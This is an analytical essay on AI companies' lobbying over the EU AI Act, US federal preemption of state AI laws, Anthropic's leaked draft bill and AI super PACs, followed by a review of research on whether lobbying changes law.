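Two governments demanded what the start-ups had already asked for. There is good evidence that the start-ups had access to government, but much less evidence of what anyone said in private. The most direct testimony comes from Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, Dust. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron to which Mistral was also invited, Polu wrote that he had seen the state announce something based on what he had said a week earlier. In the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the Act, PYMNTS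 reported. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied that the government spoke for private interests.

The governments also had their own motives. In April 2023, two months before the first meeting on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of the press coverage. France fought Parliament just as hard over police surveillance, where Mistral had no obvious stake. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) documents that effort using more than 100 records of Council meetings.

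O's personal position attracted the most criticism. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* says that when he left office, France's transparency authority barred him for three years from lobbying or owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory says the ban on lobbying applied only to his former colleagues in government, and that his Mistral shares have reportedly earned him €23 million. Barrot answered that it was the authority's job to prevent conflicts of interest.

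O told the inquiry under oath in May 2026 that he had nothing against strict rules for risky uses, but that it made no sense to regulate a technology for its power regardless of whether someone used it to study clouds or to recommend cat videos. He would have tied the duties to risky applications or to a company's number of users. He also said that his views had not changed since he was a minister. Corporate Europe Observatory had contrasted his campaign with a remark from 2022, when he said that Europe needed more regulation even if that meant a different framework from the American one. That remark is compatible with his campaign if he meant rules on uses.

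Other parts of his testimony were weaker. He said the provisions he objected to had appeared in September 2023, but Parliament had already adopted duties for foundation models in June. When the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked which articles caused problems, he could not remember.

Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to the American companies. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, reported that the companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The overlap doesn't prove that it was, but an official weighing Mistral's argument about European independence would have had good reason to know about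 the talks.

### What the final Act requires

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. France, Germany and Italy did not get the purely voluntary code they wanted, and Parliament gave up most of the duties it had sought for every foundation model, including checks on fundamental rights.

The Act's final text requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose a "systemic risk."

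The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires only notification, although O told the inquiry that developers above the threshold have to request authorization.

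In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory thought GPT-4 was the only system over the threshold. Two days after the December deal, Mistral had released Mixtral 8x7B, a downloadable model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many tests. Verfassungsblog's *What’s Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) used Mixtral to illustrate what the negotiators had left out, starting with mandatory basic safety standards for every model. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us." Andrulis said it was fine, after "significant improvements on the finish line."

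The exemption that had pleased OpenAI in Parliament's text also survived in a similar form. Companies decide for themselves whether it applies to their product, and Maggiore and colleagues found that Parliament's legal service had objected to giving them so much discretion.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the Commission had independent experts work out the details in the voluntary Code of Practice. Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses must still show compliance by other means.

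Companies lobbied over the drafts of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meyer (2025) reported that by March, lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the EU would dilute its rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Two campaign groups later claimed that the companies had better access to the drafting than others and used it to weaken the code. The Commission denied that they had better access, according to Euronews (2025).

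The Commission published the code in July 2025, about two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral said they would sign, and Aleph Alpha committed to it on July 29, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

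At the start of that month, however, Mistral had joined more than 45 business leaders in requesting a two-year "clock stop" on the Act, as Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reported. The Commission did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and providers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission's power to fine those providers took effect a year later.

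### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules as part of a "digital omnibus," a package of amendments to several of the EU's digital laws. Duties due in August 2026 would instead start once technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

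According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed the omnibus largely to lobbying by big technology companies. But governments and manufacturers were also pushing for changes, and some wanted more than a delay. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* that in January 2026 France looked for allies to separate the urgent postponement from the other amendments, to allow time for deeper reform.

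One round of negotiations failed over industrial AI. The center-right group in Parliament, backed by German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, wanted to take most AI in machinery and medical devices out of the Act's scope. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reported that the aim was to spare companies such as Siemens and Bosch from double regulation. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, objected that the change would split one framework into twelve, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

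By then the model developers were asking for less, at least publicly. In its July 2026 entry in the German lobbying register, published by the Bundestag (2026), Aleph Alpha asked for uniform enforcement across the EU with little bureaucracy. Mensch told the French inquiry that Mistral could cope with the rules and had five people working on compliance, but that the burden would deter anyone starting a company. He added, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), that companies need lobbyists to get new rules applied in their favor, and that the Americans win because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

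O testified the next day, when Chatelain was already saying that the high-risk rules would be delayed. O regretted the delay. His new company makes AI products for children's education, and he said that the rules would be bad for his business but should apply to anyone who gives children AI tools.

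## What did they do about federal preemption of state AI laws?

European lobbyists had to persuade the EU to change or delay its own Act, but American companies could also ask Congress to override state laws they disliked. According to Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and its member companies made removing state AI laws a priority. They wanted a federal framework that would also limit developers' liability and keep safety standards voluntary.

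### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can state in a statute which state laws it displaces. Even if it doesn't, a court can rule that a state law is displaced because nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or because it would obstruct what Congress set out to do. A displaced law can't be enforced, even if the state never repeals it.

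Preemption can take away protection that people already have. If Congress passed a one-line ban on state AI laws, developers would no longer have to report serious safety incidents to California, as SB 53 requires, and they would not have to report them to a federal agency instead. The campaign against SB 1047 could not have had that effect, because that bill never came into force.

How much power a state loses depends on how the preemption clause is worded. A ceiling bars states from demanding more than federal law does, while a floor sets a federal minimum and allows stricter state laws. Sponsors can also add savings clauses, which protect whole categories of state law, or let the preemption expire after a few years. Even a ceiling would make people safer if the federal rules were stricter than every state's, at least until advances in the technology made those rules outdated.

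### OpenAI's request and the ten-year moratorium

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It asked for relief from the 781 AI-related bills that, by its count, state legislators had introduced so far that year. In exchange, developers would voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and share what they had learned. That August, Lehane offered Newsom a similar bargain, asking California to treat companies with a federal safety agreement as compliant with state requirements. Both proposals would have let companies replace a legal duty with a voluntary arrangement.

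The House of Representatives went further and put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a 2025 budget bill. The Senate can pass this kind of bill by a simple majority, so the moratorium did not need the usual three-fifths. The moratorium came with no federal safety standard. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

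Anthropic opposed preemption of this kind. In December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a defense of the company's record, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had spent 2025 and 2026 mainly fighting several attempts at preemption, mostly in private. He was answering a critic, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic did in private. But Anthropic also opposed preemption publicly in June 2026, when it urged Congress to leave state laws alone unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*.

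### The $600 billion estimate

Four months after the Senate vote, Trevor Wagener, the chief economist of another trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue he expected because companies would adopt AI faster without the state laws. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption much less than Wagener assumed, most of the $600 billion would not materialize.

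The estimate is also a poor guide to the effects of safety laws. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. As Shaw notes, the laws states passed that year dealt with subjects including deepfakes, data privacy and automated hiring. Only a few concerned the developers of frontier models. A hospital that buys an AI system has no duties under SB 53, so the law seems unlikely to delay the purchase. Even a correct estimate of the government's gain would leave out the cost of any harm that the state laws would have prevented.

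CCIA also opposed AI bills in individual states. At a hearing in March 2026, it opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut. In May its state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment," but Lamont signed it.

### Pressure from the White House

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose part of the funding from a federal broadband program. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework's sense of urgency.

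In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement arguing that existing federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had argued since December that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC told the commission that the commission has no such authority either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

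Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced the Act with a weaker version that relies on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Colorado may have had other reasons for the change. Still, a company's lawyers may be able to help get rid of a rule by suing over it, even if they never win.

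### Reverse federalism and New York's RAISE Act

While the trade associations pressed for one federal rulebook, OpenAI's Lehane promoted "reverse federalism," his plan for large states to adopt similar laws. Developers that sell across the country would have good reason to follow those laws everywhere, because that is easier than treating each state differently. Other states could copy the laws, and Congress could later make the shared standard federal law.

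Making state laws alike can mean weakening the stricter one, as happened in New York. The RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, passed the legislature in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, a little over a week after Trump's executive order, but only once legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The rewritten law dropped the ban on releasing such models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

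New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days for most of them. New York also created a state office to oversee developers. The final law was weaker than the bill but in some ways stronger than California's. Comparing the bill with the final law can't show how much of the rewriting the industry caused.

OpenAI was praising state laws while its president, Greg Brockman, paid for a campaign to override them. Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that these positions, along with the company's request for mandatory federal rules, are consistent if OpenAI cares most about who writes the rules. That is a plausible guess about its motives, but a company can write a good rule for selfish reasons, and OpenAI had just asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

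A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would have gone further than SB 53 by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Amodei lists Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana among the states where Anthropic has pushed for bills stronger than SB 53.

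### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In late May 2026 a nonprofit arm of ITI took a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days to meet executives from companies such as Google and Nvidia. The aides included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after they returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Shaw reported the trip as part of the industry's campaign for preemption. The trip is good evidence that the industry had access to congressional staff, but four days is too short for it to have had much effect on a 269-page draft that people in Washington had long expected.

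The draft bill would have blocked states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, while leaving them free to regulate how people use one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) listed the laws at stake, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws, though nothing in the bill distinguished this from preempting them.

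In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company might escape oversight. Breaking the safety rules could have cost them up to $1 million a day. They would also have needed an outside audit twice a year. California's legislature had removed an outside audit requirement from SB 53, so on this point the federal draft was stricter than the state law it would have displaced.

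ITI praised the draft, but safety groups objected, mainly to what the states would lose. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling just when the technology was changing fast. His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk, but he thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

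On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. Its savings clauses protected general laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing rules. The sponsors defended preemption by arguing that developers need one clear set of national rules instead of a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

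The bill moved slowly. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. In November the Democrats won the House. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let a state law survive if it protected people more than the federal one. By November 29 she had not released the full text.

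A floor would preserve the strictest parts of the state laws, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. One state might make developers submit confidential test results to its regulators, while the federal law makes them publish a shorter report. It wouldn't be obvious which protects people more, and a developer that dislikes the state rule would have a reason to sue. A floor would also leave companies with much of the patchwork of state laws that their trade associations had spent two years trying to remove. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the original bill, and it may like the new one less.

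The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not those on child safety or civil rights. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the draft would have displaced.

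Under the leaked bill, as described in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

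The complaint that Anthropic wanted to override state laws applies almost equally to the FRONTIER Act as it stood in October. Hashim found the two similar in this respect, with the important exception that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

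The critics argued more broadly that the states would give up their laws for too little. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft required the court to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but not what might happen if the model stayed in use. Commerce could never set standards of its own, so once the state laws were gone, only Congress could make the rules stricter. But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in other areas, including companies' security and the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

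Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like." He gave nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents, and pointed out that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not also limit regulation. He promised to revise the text to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the draft failed Cimino's own test because the federal standard it offered was not very strong.

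Amodei conceded more than Cimino had. In his December post he wrote that the preemption language was too broad and that the company should not have presented its ideas in what looked like a complete bill. He now wants federal law to serve mainly as a floor. He did not change his position on the courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because it never has to explain itself, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge has to be rigorous. This has some merit as an argument for involving a judge, but it does not explain why the draft should restrict the states as well.

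Amodei said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's proposals in the form of a bill, and that he told his team to go ahead. He said he never read the text because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law, though he accepted responsibility for the mistakes. He also said he wrote most of the letter that Hank Dempsey signed in 2024 proposing amendments to SB 1047. If both accounts are accurate, the staff who drafted the preemption clause in 2026 had much more freedom than Dempsey did, even though Dempsey was the one publicly named.

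### The super PACs

The fight over preemption also moved into the 2026 elections. The Leading the Future network supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

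Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

OpenAI tried to distance itself from Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, the company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that no outside political group spoke for it. It said that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations." The statement also set out standards for honest advocacy and allowed employees to advise political groups in their own time.

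Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Lehane had helped found the network, as Lapowsky had also reported. This does not contradict OpenAI's statement if Lehane, too, was acting for himself. But it is hard to separate the private politics of a company's chief lobbyist from his job when both concern the same laws. Some OpenAI employees were unconvinced by the distinction, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after they objected.

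The two networks spent the most on the June Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat, in which Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was more than two-fifths of what the networks spent on all the year's primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore defeated an author of a safety law without getting an opponent of regulation nominated. It may still have warned other state legislators that supporting such a law could hurt them in later elections.

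By mid-October, Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, much less than their early funding had suggested they would. Safety groups were spending more. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.

In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Over the whole election cycle, AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts cryptocurrency and AI money together and reports that most of what these industries spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. It was a bad year for Republicans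 generally, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about preemption.

Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

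## Did the advocacy change what became law?

Much of the AI industry's election money in 2026 went to candidates who lost, but its lobbying may have worked better. The lobbying's effect matters for blame because responsibility for an outcome depends partly on having contributed to it. If Governor Newsom would have vetoed SB 1047 whatever anyone told him, OpenAI may still have been wrong to send its letter opposing the bill, but the letter did not cause the veto.

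### Why getting what one asked for proves little

When a company asks a legislator to delete a clause from a bill and she does, the request may not have caused the deletion. She may have disliked the clause already, or twenty other groups may have asked for the same thing. She may even have told the company's lobbyist that the clause was negotiable, in which case her doubts led to the request. Lobbyists have good reason to ask for what they think they can get, which can make them look more powerful than they are.

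Real influence is just as easy to miss. A company that fails to defeat a bill may still have weakened it. And if a legislator leaves a strict rule out of her first draft because she expects companies to fight it, there will be no lobbying request as evidence of their influence.

The evidence is stronger when an official changes position soon after a meeting, or when the person who made a change explains why, but outsiders seldom learn of either.

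### Two studies of AI companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for signs of regulatory capture, which they define as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. In January and February 2024 Wei held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Wei showed them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

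| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, or promoting academics who already agree |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
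| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only advocacy is lobbying in the usual sense. Agenda-setting is closer to what a company's policy researchers do, and some interviewees thought companies had set the agenda by publishing voluntary safety policies. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 fit that view, since both bills included requirements for companies to write and follow documents much like the ones they already had. But agenda-setting can strengthen the law as well as weaken it.

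The study records informed opinion. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and they approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Such people would know more, though they might have reasons to play down their influence. The interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had.

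For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, disregard for existing laws and the hiring of former officials, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Two researchers labeled each article separately. Their labels matched exactly on 21 articles and had nothing in common on 35. They settled the differences by discussion and ended up with 249 instances of the mechanisms.

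The counts depend heavily on which articles are included. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection of stories about regulation and capture, but in only 3% of the other 75, which were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final EU negotiations. The counts also omit lobbying that no reporter heard about and give failed campaigns the same weight as successful ones. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results do not address whether any of this affected regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency, but other evidence is needed to support that.

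Their work is more useful for showing what companies argue. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress all made a version of it against SB 1047. If the argument persuaded Newsom, nobody can tell whose version did.

### Does lobbying usually work?

Political scientists have long studied lobbying, but Yackee (2010) wrote that they knew surprisingly little about its influence on policy. Yackee was reviewing *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the most thorough attempt to find out. Baumgartner and colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what issue each had worked on most recently. For four years, they followed the resulting 98 issues, which ranged from trade with China to obscure payment rates for social workers. Policy had not changed on about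 70% of the issues after two years, or on about 60% after four.

Money was a poor predictor of who would win. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. An earlier paper, *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), describes a campaign by nearly 100 groups to abolish a 3% phone-bill tax dating from the Spanish-American War. The groups had money and good connections, the public liked the idea, and nobody organized against it. The House passed the repeal with only two votes against. But the Senate had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus was gone.

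Lobbying may still have an effect. The two sides had roughly equal resources on most issues, and one side had a large advantage on only 19 of the 98. When resources are equal, they can't predict which side will win, but a side that stopped lobbying would probably lose.

Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how much a resource advantage helps. They compared sides at the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources relative to their opponents. The chance of success after two years rose from 76% to 94% for sides defending the status quo, and from 17% to 32% for sides seeking change. If the extra resources caused these differences, about four in five of the richer side's victories in defending the status quo would have happened anyway, but nearly half of its victories in seeking change depended on the advantage. Blocking a new law is therefore weaker evidence of a company's power than getting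 an existing law changed.

The president had more influence on the outcome than money did. Defenders of the status quo had an 88% chance of success when the administration was not pushing for change and a 29% chance when it was.

These figures describe federal politics from around 1999 to 2002, before super PACs existed. They are also averages across issues at every stage, most of which never came close to a final decision. By September 2024, SB 1047 had passed both chambers and needed only Newsom's signature, so the usual advantage of the status quo is little evidence of what he would do.

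### Helping allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as a way to help legislators rather than change their minds. Legislators have too little time and staff to work on every issue they care about. A lobbyist who specializes in one issue can supply research, draft amendments and count votes.

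In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator divides a limited budget of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. The lobbyist enlarges that budget without changing the legislator's preferences. If a lobbyist writes a speech that a legislator was going to give anyway and saves her ten hours, she might spend three of them on AI and seven on housing. To avoid this, the lobbyist picks the allies who care most about the issue and offers help that they can use only by doing work of their own, such as a draft amendment that needs a sponsor. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. They predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially powerful ones such as committee leaders, and will seldom approach undecided legislators.

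If Hall and Deardorff are right, a lobbyist can't escape responsibility just by showing that the legislator was already on the company's side, because without the lobbyist's help the legislator might have opposed the bill but done nothing about it. The theory fits a veto less well, because a governor who dislikes a bill needs little help to reject it. To affect a veto, a lobbyist would usually have to persuade the governor. Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion happens but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

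### SB 1047

The best evidence of influence in the three cases concerns the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047. Wiener said they took Anthropic's concerns into account, and several match the company's letter. But Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury penalty, and Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that he had met with the bill's fiercest opponents as well as its constructive critics. The amended bill never became law, so Anthropic's advocacy changed its text without directly changing anyone's legal duties.

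Newsom's veto changed what became law, but its causes are harder to establish. He seemed open to persuasion. Days before the veto, he said that the decision on a bill like this one depended on "who the last person on the call was," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Venture capital firms hired lobbyists to fight the bill, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, identifies Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as one of Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyists. It adds that the investor Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. But Hollywood celebrities and others in the industry were pressing Newsom to sign.

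Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even without the advocacy against it. He had been close to the technology industry since his time as mayor of San Francisco, and he twice vetoed bills to require human operators in heavy driverless vehicles. SiliconANGLE described the SB 1047 veto as unsurprising. But the Los Angeles Times noted that he had just signed limits on addictive social media feeds for minors, which two technology trade groups opposed. His record shows sympathy for the industry, though he did not always do what it wanted.

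Newsom's explanation gives little reason to think OpenAI persuaded him, since he rejected its case for leaving these risks to the federal government. His message was closer to a letter that members of Congress had written on August 15. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they called the methods for reducing AI risks "still in their infancy" and complained that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes. Newsom called the technology "still in its infancy," asked for rules based on evidence, and pointed to over a dozen bills he had signed that month on specific, known risks. The phrase is common, and he may have reached the same view on his own.

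Companies could also have influenced him through those members of Congress. Transformer says that Google lobbied hard against the bill and was a major donor to three of the members. But donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and a representative from Silicon Valley has many constituents in the industry.

Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that officials who couldn't judge the bill's effects may have heard so many warnings from industry that a veto seemed safer. This is plausible, and it would make the industry as a whole partly responsible for the veto, though the effect of any single letter would be very small. Newsom also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. OpenAI encouraged the worry about losing them, but a governor can have that worry without hearing from a lobbyist.

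Whatever caused the veto also shaped SB 53, because Wiener now had to write a bill that the same governor would sign.

### The EU AI Act

The overlap between OpenAI's 2022 white paper and Parliament's text does little to show that OpenAI influenced the text, partly because Google and Microsoft were also lobbying to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category.

The evidence for Mistral and Aleph Alpha is stronger, because both companies had access to government, and France and Germany then took up their position. Two of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed independently brought up Cédric O's work for Mistral, which adds a little to this evidence, although both may have read the same press reports.

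The German and French governments had reasons of their own, as the German ministry's early memo and France's fight over police surveillance suggest. Italy joined the proposal for a voluntary code, although neither company was Italian. A minister who wanted a European rival to OpenAI would probably have been suspicious of the rules even without the lobbying.

But that minister would still have needed someone to explain which rules would hurt and what to propose instead. Hall and Deardorff's theory fits this well, even though it is about legislators. The French and German governments probably already wanted to protect the start-ups, but the start-ups may well have supplied the arguments and made the governments fight harder.

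The advocacy had a limited effect on the final law, because the three governments did not get their voluntary code. It more plausibly influenced the details. One of Wei's interviewees described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for the strictest duties. The final Act has both an open-source exemption and a high threshold, but the interviewee was describing the industry in general, so this does not show that Mistral obtained either.

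### Federal preemption

Companies that wanted Congress to override state laws were trying to change the status quo, and so far they have failed. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, the administration's support helped more than money did, but the White House's backing has not yet been enough to get an override passed.

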